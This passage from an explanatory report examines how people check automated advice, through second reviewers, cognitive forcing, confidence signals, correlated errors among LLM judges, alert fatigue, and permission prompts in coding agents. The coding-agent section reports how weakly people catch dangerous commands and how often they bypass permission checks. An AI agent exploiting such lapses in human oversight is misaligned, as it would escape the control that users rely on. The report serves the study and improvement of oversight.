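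These costs rise quickly as errors become rarer. If only one invoice in 1,000 were wrong, the best check in the table would cost about $2,080 per extra error caught, more than twice the $1,000 saved. The employer could still use a second checker for large payments, where a missed error costs more.

The employer also has to decide what happens when the two people disagree. If either can hold an invoice, the pair catches more errors but also holds back more correct invoices. Suppose each person wrongly holds 1% of correct invoices, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second checker then adds about ten false holds per 1,000 invoices. These cost roughly $490 and raise the cost of each extra error caught from $208 to about $410. Requiring both people to object would reduce false holds, but the pair would catch fewer errors. Sending disagreements to a third person might recover some of those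 missed errors but would take more labour.

### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human check for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This duty will apply from December 2027, like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses.

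The word "separately" rules out a second person who simply signs under the first. Suppose one officer confirms 30% of false matches. If a second officer has the same error rate and makes unrelated mistakes, both will confirm only 9% of them. If the second officer instead accepts 90% of the false matches that the first confirmed, the figure is 27%.

Both officers may still look at the same proposed match. A false match can be convincing because the system picked it for its resemblance to the person on camera, so both officers may well make the same mistake. The rule also covers only people the system has identified, so a second officer doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone.

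Requiring both people to confirm a match also lets either of them block a correct one. That is reasonable if a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed identification, but someone who was correctly identified will sometimes be let go. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. These are among the settings where a wrong identification could do the most harm.

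### Slower work, defensive decisions and unfair blame

People who are held accountable may take longer even when nobody checks their work a second time. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment as Wilkins's thesis, found that participants who expected to justify their strategy took more time. The extra time can be worthwhile if people spend it comparing evidence, but not if they spend it writing explanations that nobody reads.

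Accountability can also change which mistakes people prefer to make. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it may shift the threshold at which forecasters report a threat without improving their forecasts overall.

The same could happen to the clerk if her manager investigates every wrong payment but never asks about correct invoices she held. Suppose she catches six of ten errors in 1,000 invoices and wrongly holds 1% of the correct ones. To protect herself, she starts holding invoices on weaker evidence. If her judgements follow the signal detection model in the section on planted errors and her sensitivity stays the same, she would have to hold about 86 more correct invoices to catch nine of the ten errors. Her record would improve from four wrong payments to one, but the change would save her employer $3,000 and cost it about $4,300.

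Blame can also discourage checking. If a clerk overrides the program and is wrong, the mistake is plainly hers, but if she follows it and pays the wrong amount, she can blame the program. A manager who treats overrides more harshly than wrong approvals therefore gives her a reason to stop checking. Her performance review should count both the errors she misses and the correct amounts she rejects, weighted by what each costs.

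Some errors are also impossible for the clerk to detect. If a supplier forges the delivery note to match a false invoice, she will find nothing wrong however carefully she compares the two. Holding her responsible would be unfair and wouldn't improve her checking. Managers may also overestimate how much a person could have contributed when the machine was much better at the task.

In a fairer review, the employer would ask what information she had, whether it could have revealed the error, and whether she had enough time and authority to act on it. The employer would need to keep the documents and recommendation as they appeared when she decided. Otherwise the reviewer, who knows that the payment was wrong, may see an obvious warning in information that the clerk never had.

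## Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing uses a screen or procedure to make the clerk do some of her own thinking before she can accept the program's answer. An audit may also give her a reason to check, but it comes after she has approved the payment. Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who are about to act on a first impression.

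Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely weigh each recommendation separately. Because careful thought takes effort, they form a general view of how good the machine is and apply it to every case. A forcing procedure is meant to interrupt that habit.

### Four procedures

The clerk's employer could choose between four forms of cognitive forcing:

- Deciding first. She compares the invoice with the delivery note and enters the amount she would pay. The program then shows its own figure, and she keeps her answer or changes it.
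- Waiting. She opens the invoice, and the program holds back its recommendation for 30 seconds. She can use the time to read the delivery note. The recommendation then appears, and she decides.
- Asking. She opens the invoice and sees no recommendation. She can decide alone, or click a button to see the program's view before she decides.
- Completing a partial explanation. The program recommends an amount and gives only some of its reasons. She works out the missing ones from the documents and then decides.

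Only the first procedure requires her to give her own answer, and she can guess. In the others, she can look at her phone for the 30 seconds, click the button immediately or ignore the gap in the explanation.

### Replacing carbohydrates in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three procedures on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

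The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

Two comparison designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, along with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations, but participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. A sixth design had no AI. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

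| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first raised the rate at which they rejected wrong suggestions from 36% to 52%. Some who rejected a wrong suggestion then picked another wrong ingredient, so fewer than 52% of the answers to these questions were right. Even people who had to think first did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

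Overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues do not report separate results for questions the AI got right, so the third row gives estimates calculated from their other figures and the 25% error rate. On those questions, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, which cancelled most of the gain on questions the AI got wrong. The averages behind this estimate have standard errors of two to four points, so the true loss could be close to zero.

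If the estimate is right, forcing people to think first produces more correct answers in this task only when the AI is wrong on more than about one question in five. If the AI were wrong on one in ten, people would get two or three fewer answers right in every 100. Forcing can therefore reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse, particularly when the AI is accurate.

The results were weaker for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people made the right decision 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with immediate advice and 18% with no AI. Across all questions, they were right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with immediate advice, which is not a significant difference.

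The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the experiment gives an employer no basis for choosing between them. Unlike an employer, the researchers could also exclude their least careful participants. They excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, on most questions, those people had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate.

On five-point scales, participants in this study rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64). Their ratings of trust (3.72 against 3.91), willingness to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) and difficulty (2.84 against 2.86) did not differ significantly. People often cite the study as evidence that users dislike the designs that work, but that claim rests largely on correlations. Participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice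 was wrong, which may be because trusting people follow more advice whatever the design.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

The personality trait called need for cognition is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split the participants into a high half and a low half.

| | High need for cognition: advice at once | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: advice at once | Low: forcing |
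|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Complete decision right when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |

Forcing significantly improved the complete decision only in the high half, and Buçinca and colleagues concluded that it benefited those people more. The evidence for a difference is modest. When the AI was wrong, forcing improved people's choice of the right ingredient by 21 points in one half and 17 in the other, and the researchers report no direct test of whether one half gained more, having analysed the two separately. However, Sander de Jong reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) that experiments he and his colleagues published in 2025 found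 a similar pattern.

A difference like this matters because an average can hide it. Suppose two clerks check invoices with equal numbers of errors, and one catches 60% of them and the other 40%. Forcing raises the first clerk's rate to 80% and leaves the second's unchanged. The average catch rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the second clerk now accounts for three-quarters of the missed errors.

People low in need for cognition needed more help in this experiment, since they picked the right ingredient much less often overall. But they followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than the high half did. When the advice was immediate and wrong, 38% of their answers were errors the AI had not suggested, compared with 16% in the high half. They may have needed to learn more about carbohydrates, which no forcing procedure would teach them.

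The people who gained more from forcing also liked it less. In the high half, forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant drops. The low half's ratings did not change significantly. An employer that judged forcing by complaints might therefore hear mostly from the people it helped. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people less inclined to think hard, who might accept it, but they did not test this.

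De Jong reports that participants in the 2025 experiments engaged with forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and relied on the AI when they didn't. If reviewers generally behave this way, forcing will help least with the cases they find hardest.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

Those 2025 experiments, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel), used partial explanations as the forcing procedure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of partial explanations and similar designs found less overreliance and, in some cases, more learning with no loss of accuracy on the task.

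To show that leaving a gap in an explanation helps, a study has to compare partial explanations with full ones. If it compares them only with no explanation, any improvement could come from the part that people were given. A gap can also make an explanation less helpful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) predicts that explanations help when they reduce the effort of engaging with a task, and a missing step adds effort.

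### Deciding first, and sticking to it

Studies of asking people to decide before they see an algorithm's advice have mostly found small effects. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared ways of presenting an algorithm's predictions to people who had to make their own. According to *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), people in that study were marginally more accurate when they had to record a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. The 2022 paper adds that a similar experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues in 2021 detected no difference.

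Fogliato and colleagues then tested professionals on the kind of work they do. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and recorded whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven of them saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answers.

Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's flags agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the flags at once. The gap was wider for findings the AI had flagged, of which the first group reported 65% and the second 71%. For findings that needed urgent care, the two groups were nearly equal (65% and 67%). The order seems to have mattered mainly for less serious findings, perhaps because both groups took more care over the serious ones.

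Each finding is either present or absent, so a radiologist who is wrong when the AI is right has rejected a correct output. The published accuracy figures therefore show both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. The first two rows below cover only findings on which experts usually agree.

| | AI shown at once | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| False rejection rate | 4% | 6% |
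| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |

With so few radiologists, any of these differences could be chance, but they show how people can catch more of an AI's errors and still be slightly less accurate overall. The AI was wrong on about 6% of findings, so 1,000 findings would include about 60 errors and 940 correct outputs. Catching four more of every 100 errors would add about two correct answers, while rejecting two more of every 100 correct outputs would lose about 19.

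Deciding first may make people stick to their mistakes. As with accountability, someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and reopening a finished case takes effort. The radiologists' behaviour is consistent with this, as they changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

The radiologists were often wrong when they continued to disagree with the AI. Because one side must be right in every disagreement, the accuracy and agreement figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so the true share is uncertain.

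However, the same calculation gives roughly two-thirds for the radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start. They ended up disagreeing with it on 9% of findings, compared with 11% for those who decided first. The order of work therefore can't explain most of the stubbornness. Professionals seem to overrule an AI fairly often under either procedure, and deciding first may make them do so slightly more often.

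Deciding first may also leave people more settled in their views. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had decided first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group. An employer could add a step for cases where the person and the AI disagree, such as the reminder of responsibility in Liu and Wu's trial.

### Imposed delay

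A delay before the advice should work differently from a delay after it. The first gives people a chance to form a view before the advice can bias them, while the second can only help them move away from an answer they have already seen.

People who see an answer tend to start from it, and they adjust too little when time or attention is short. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) therefore treats time as a resource for correcting that bias. It describes two experiments on Mechanical Turk. The first examined how different amounts of time affect people's reliance on the AI's answer, and the second examined a strategy for allocating time that draws on the first.

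In the meal experiment's waiting design, people had to wait before they saw the advice. Buçinca and colleagues based this design on a 2019 paper by Park and colleagues, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. As its title indicates, people judged the algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. This should help them decide when to follow its advice, but they may still not find the right answer when they reject it.

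An employer that makes staff wait for advice also has to explain the delay. In the meal experiment, participants saw a message saying that the AI was processing the image, although the researchers had prepared its answers in advance. An employer that told its staff the same thing about an instant system would be deceiving them. If it told them the truth, they might resent the wait or use it to start on the next invoice.

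### Questions about a language model's plan

Asking users to decide first is harder when the output is a long document, because they would have to write their own version before reading the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues tested a shorter exercise. Their 214 participants worked on writing tasks with a language model, which produced a plan of its steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to answer questions about the plan. They then judged whether the output was ready to use and wrote follow-up instructions.

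One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Asking both kinds seemed ineffective or even harmful.

Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an employer that asked its staff which to use would probably have picked the less effective ones. Personality also had a different effect than in the meal experiment. Need for cognition and similar traits affected how likely people were to revise their judgement of the AI's output, but overreliance depended mainly on which questions they answered.

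Extra steps can also give people more to read without making them check the advice more carefully. Fernandes et al. (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, describe an interface that shows a model's full reasoning and reveals the final answer only after a click. They warn that this can create "the wrong kind of friction", where people read more, take longer and divide their attention without evaluating the output any better.

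Evidence on whether it helps to decide before seeing a chatbot's advice is limited. The physicians in Liu and Wu's study and the medical students in Hayden and colleagues' study all gave their own diagnoses before seeing the chatbot's. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show whether deciding first helped.

### Does the kind of thinking matter?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, writes in a blog post that research on cognitive forcing disappointed her. She argues that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they were probably not deliberating in the first place, and researchers learn little from the result about how people reason. She thinks the harder problems arise when people think carefully but start from mistaken beliefs.

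The meal experiment is open to this criticism, because deciding first, waiting and asking are quite different procedures but their results did not differ significantly. All three may have worked by making people pause, or the experiment may have been too small to detect differences between them.

The writing experiment is some evidence that the content of the interruption matters, because two kinds of question about the same plan had different effects, and asking both did not help more. The radiologists' results also don't fit the idea that interruptions work just by making people think for longer, since those who decided first agreed with the AI less without taking detectably more time.

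Hullman accepts that the problems are important and that the effects may be large compared with those of other remedies. In a follow-up comment, she suggests using forcing as a baseline. Its effect would estimate how much people gain just from paying attention, and a more elaborate remedy would have to do better. For example, a study of a new kind of explanation could include a group that pauses for as long as the explanation takes to read. If both groups caught the same number of errors, the explanation would have added nothing beyond the pause.

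### What forcing costs

The table compares the costs in the two studies that give enough detail, with the figure for immediate advice in brackets.

| | Meal experiment, three forcing designs | Veterinary radiologists, deciding first |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 30 seconds added by the waiting design; no times reported for the others | No detectable difference; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray |
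| Correct advice | Right ingredient on about 67% of questions when the AI was right (72%) | 6% of correct outputs rejected (4%) |
| Acceptance | Complexity rated 2.95 out of 5 (2.64); trust 3.72 (3.91) | AI useful for 17% of X-rays (36%) |

The result on time surprised Fogliato and colleagues, who had expected deciding first to slow people down. Radiologists took from one minute to more than six per X-ray, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Those who decided first may also have looked only briefly at the AI's assessment. They were less inclined to say the AI had made them faster, averaging 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

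For the clerk, rejecting correct advice could cost far more than the time spent waiting. A 30-second wait costs $0.30 at her wage. Suppose it raises her catch rate by 16 percentage points, as forcing did in the meal experiment, and that a missed error still costs $1,000 and a false rejection $50. If the wait caused no extra false rejections, it would pay for itself if the program got about one invoice in 530 wrong. If it also made her hold back five more of every 100 correct invoices, the program would have to get about one invoice in 58 wrong for the wait to pay for itself.

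These figures assume that forcing keeps working. De Jong points out that most such studies last a single session and that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with familiar warnings. He also doubts that organisations will keep a slower tool when they measure staff by speed and a competitor offers the same advice faster. People who reflect only when prompted may also never develop the habit of doing so on their own.

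Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the earlier example, the program got 8% of foreign-currency invoices wrong and about 0.22% of the others. If the 30-second wait led people to wrongly reject five more of every 100 correct invoices, it would still gain the employer about $10.20 on each foreign-currency invoice, but it would lose about $2.44 on each of the others.

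## Signals shown at the moment of decision

To use forcing only where errors are likely, an employer needs a way to identify those cases. A decision-time signal can do this because it appears with a particular output and varies between outputs. The clerk's program might put a red mark beside invoices where its confidence is low and a green mark beside the rest. A general warning applies equally to every invoice, so it gives her no reason to check one more carefully than another. The fixed "Verify" prompt in the NASA crew study had the same weakness.

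Even a specific warning, such as the one about foreign-currency invoices, covers only a pattern that someone has already found, whereas a signal can use anything the program can calculate about the current invoice.

### How good a signal has to be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program gets ten of 1,000 invoices wrong and the signal turns red for 100 of the 1,000. The clerk applies the checking procedure from the earlier example only to the red ones. As before, it raises her catch rate by 30 percentage points, leads her to hold back one more of every 100 correct invoices and costs $0.50 per invoice. The other 900 invoices are marked green, which reassures her, so her catch rate on them falls by ten percentage points.

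| Errors marked red | Error rate among red invoices | Error rate among green invoices | Net gain per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1% | 1% | −$700 |
| 5 of 10 | 5% | 0.56% | +$900 |
| 8 of 10 | 8% | 0.22% | +$2,100 |

The signal in the first row does no better than chance, and it does harm because it falsely reassures her about nine of the ten errors. A signal has to mark about three of the ten errors red for its benefit to offset the harm.

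Applying the procedure to all 1,000 invoices, without any signal, would gain about $2,000. The signal in the second row is much better than chance, but using it would gain less than that. When checking costs little and a missed error costs a lot, a mediocre signal is a poor reason to check less.

### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of such a signal with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with training in AI, to work through six written cases with or without a "nudge". All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

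Physicians in the nudge group saw the advice alongside ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. They also saw a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

The language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 supplied the ratings. GPT-5.1 was also the adviser, so only two of the three ratings came from other models. According to the trial's registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light is red when the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning.

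The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial with AI-trained physicians, altered advice lowered scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover around half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The trial can't show which addition helped, because every physician in the nudge group saw both. The accuracy figure is a general warning with a number in it. If it produced most of the benefit, the result is only weak evidence about signals that vary with the case. Separating the two effects would require additional groups that saw only the figure or only the light.

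The light may also have worked just by catching physicians' attention and making them pause, whatever its colour, much as the forcing procedures did. A control group shown lights of random colours would show how much of the gain came from pausing and how much from the information.

Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a tool for routine use. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, scores rose by about 15 points on each of them. With one recommendation in 20 wrong, the same effect would raise the average score by less than one point. If physicians also lost two points on each case with a correct recommendation, the trial's result would imply a larger gain on the altered cases, but at this lower error rate the average score would still fall by about one point.

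The planted errors may also have made the light look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it had not given in that form. It may spot such errors more easily than its own mistakes, which it would have to rate in routine use.

This is a single trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026 before peer review, but its result is the most encouraging so far for people using chatbots.

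### A disclaimer, highlighted words and an implied answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a less encouraging experiment. The researchers recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

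One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with an identical reminder to verify it each time. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, in strong red below about 37% and pink between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the last step themselves.

Bo and colleagues give figures for both the catch rate and the false rejection rate on the logic questions, but only for cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

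| | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 62% | 48% |
| Implied answer | 63% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers both raised the catch rate significantly. False rejections also seem to have risen, although those differences were not significant. If we take the averages at face value and assume that both kinds of mistake cost the same, highlighting would be worth having only if more than 44% of the advice was wrong. For the clerk, a missed error costs 20 times as much as a false rejection, so the threshold would be about 4%, before counting any extra time.

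Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. This is surprising because it was the one addition that gave no information about the particular answer.

I wouldn't put much weight on the disclaimer's success, because it was one of 36 comparisons with plain advice across the two tasks and had a p-value of 0.04. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the balance in the jar task, and none of the three additions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to errors by AI advisers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions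 of where a system tends to fail looked more promising and, in one study, improved error detection in three kinds of task.

The failure of highlighting is easier to explain. A model's probability for a word measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. A model may give "large" a low probability in a correct sentence because "big" would also fit, and it may give a wrong number a high probability. Bo and colleagues told participants that highlighted words were uncertain but not how that uncertainty was measured. Highlighting a different kind of uncertainty could work better.

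In the jar task, leaving out the final answer made people much more likely to reject advice, whether it was good or bad. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people resisted bad advice 43% of the time, up from 15%, but also ignored good advice 33% of the time, up from 9%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants did not think the advice was worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

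People spent significantly longer on advice with highlighting or an implied answer, and in the jar task the implied answer nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. The disclaimer added little time. All three additions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also lowered people's ratings of how accurate the advice was and how confident it made them.

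Those ratings did not reflect better judgement. Across all groups in the logic task, people's confidence rose more when they followed bad advice or ignored good advice than when they chose correctly. Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, so they were more engaged than someone who asks a chatbot and reads the reply.

### Confidence scores

A program can also show in words or numbers how uncertain an answer is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, and that people relied too much on wrong answers as a result. Since then, researchers have tried adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across several studies of added phrases and highlighting, some kinds of uncertainty information helped and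 others didn't.

An employer can compare a program's numerical confidence scores with its results to see whether the scores are well calibrated. If the program is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it is overconfident, and someone who takes the score literally will check too little.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared well-calibrated confidence scores with scores that were too high or too low. In the first of its two experiments, scores that were too high led people to follow wrong advice more often. The researchers' statistical model linked this to a 6.2-point drop in how much the AI improved people's accuracy. Scores that were too low led people to reject good advice, which the model linked to a 9.1-point drop, though other effects reduced the total drop to 5.4 points. The split between these effects depends on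 the model's assumptions, but the results suggest that scores that are too low can do as much harm as scores that are too high.

Well-calibrated confidence scores don't always help people choose what to check. If a program reports 99% confidence on every invoice and is right about 99% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its scores to decide which invoices to check.

Poor calibration is often the easier problem to fix. Suppose the program's scores are all too high but still rank the invoices in the right order. Her employer can compare past scores with the errors found and tell her to check everything below 99% instead of 95%. Changing the threshold won't help if the program scores the invoices it gets wrong as high as the ones it gets right.

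### Checkers that share the same mistakes

Asking several models to rate an answer, as in the traffic-light trial, can help when a program gives wrong answers with high confidence. How much it helps depends, as with two human checkers, on whether the models miss different errors. If three models each miss 20% of errors, the clerk will see a unanimous green light on 0.8% of errors when their misses are unrelated, but on 20% when they all miss the same ones.

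Real models fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, the three raters in a traffic light would provide about as much as two independent ones.

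Choosing models from different companies doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another or best explains it. Their nine votes were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both tended to err on the same cases.

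*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models than between weaker ones, and more between models from the same developer. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

A unanimous green light therefore deserves less trust than the number of checkers suggests. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often a panel jointly passes the same false claims and comparing its high-risk approvals with outside evidence, which for the clerk is the delivery note. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that checkers share. An employer that already keeps invoices with planted errors has such a set, though the checkers may spot planted errors more easily than the program's own.

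### Alerts that people stop reading

Even an accurate signal can lose its effect if it appears too often. People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies and drug combinations.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the healthcare system. It also describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which about 44 (92%) were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept it.

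A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. All three can be sensible responses, though some may have been excuses.

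*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, but many of the patients had taken the drug before without trouble, which gave their doctors good reason to dismiss a repeated warning. In either case, the alerts appeared after the doctors had already made their decisions.

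Interviews give better evidence that clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit, though they don't show how common this is. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described reading an alert carefully the first time and later dismissing it without noticing which drugs it named. One said, "you just click through them automatically".

People may dismiss an important alert by the same reflex. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know which alerts were true, but most override statistics don't include that.

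### Approval prompts in coding agents

Software developers now face a similar stream of prompts from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on a developer's computer and may ask permission before each command. These prompts act as security warnings, since a bad command can delete files or leak passwords. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its agent approve 97% of the prompts.

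That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore also ran a test in which approval was known to be wrong. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the clearest recent evidence that approval prompts become less effective within hours or less, and that they may have little effect even at the start.

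Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they may have cared less about damage than they would on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in finding that people review prompts badly, because it used the results to promote an automated filter that replaces most of them.

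Developers also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An employer that tracks only people's answers to the prompts would miss this.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may be rejecting plans because they disagree with the approach, rather than because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

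### What signals cost

The staff time spent on interruptions is the easiest cost to calculate. If each alert takes ten seconds to dismiss, 48 alerts per hospital admission add eight minutes to each admission. If the clerk applies the full procedure to every red mark, the checks cost $50 per 1,000 invoices.

The cost of true alerts that people ignore is harder to estimate. Even with the best signal in the table, 92 of the 100 red invoices are correct, so she usually finds nothing wrong when she stops to check one. Suppose she gets tired of this and applies the procedure to only a quarter of the red invoices. The best signal's net gain falls from about $2,100 to about $380. The middling signal, which had gained $900, now loses about $150, because she ignores most of the red marks but still relaxes when she sees a green one.

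Marking fewer invoices red would reduce false alarms, but more errors would then get a green mark. The employer could instead show only red marks and leave the other invoices blank, which might reassure her less than a green mark would.

There is some evidence of such reassurance among trainee radiologists reading mammograms with AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked them why they had changed an assessment. When they had changed their confidence but not their classification of the image, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The researchers suggest that this may be passive reassurance, in which the radiologist becomes surer without looking at the image again.

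An employer can find out how far to trust a green mark by auditing a random sample of the invoices that carry it. If the signal is good, the sample has to be large. At an error rate of 0.22%, a thorough audit of 450 green invoices would find about one error on average, so estimating the rate with any confidence would take several thousand.

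## Explanations, and evidence that makes checking cheap

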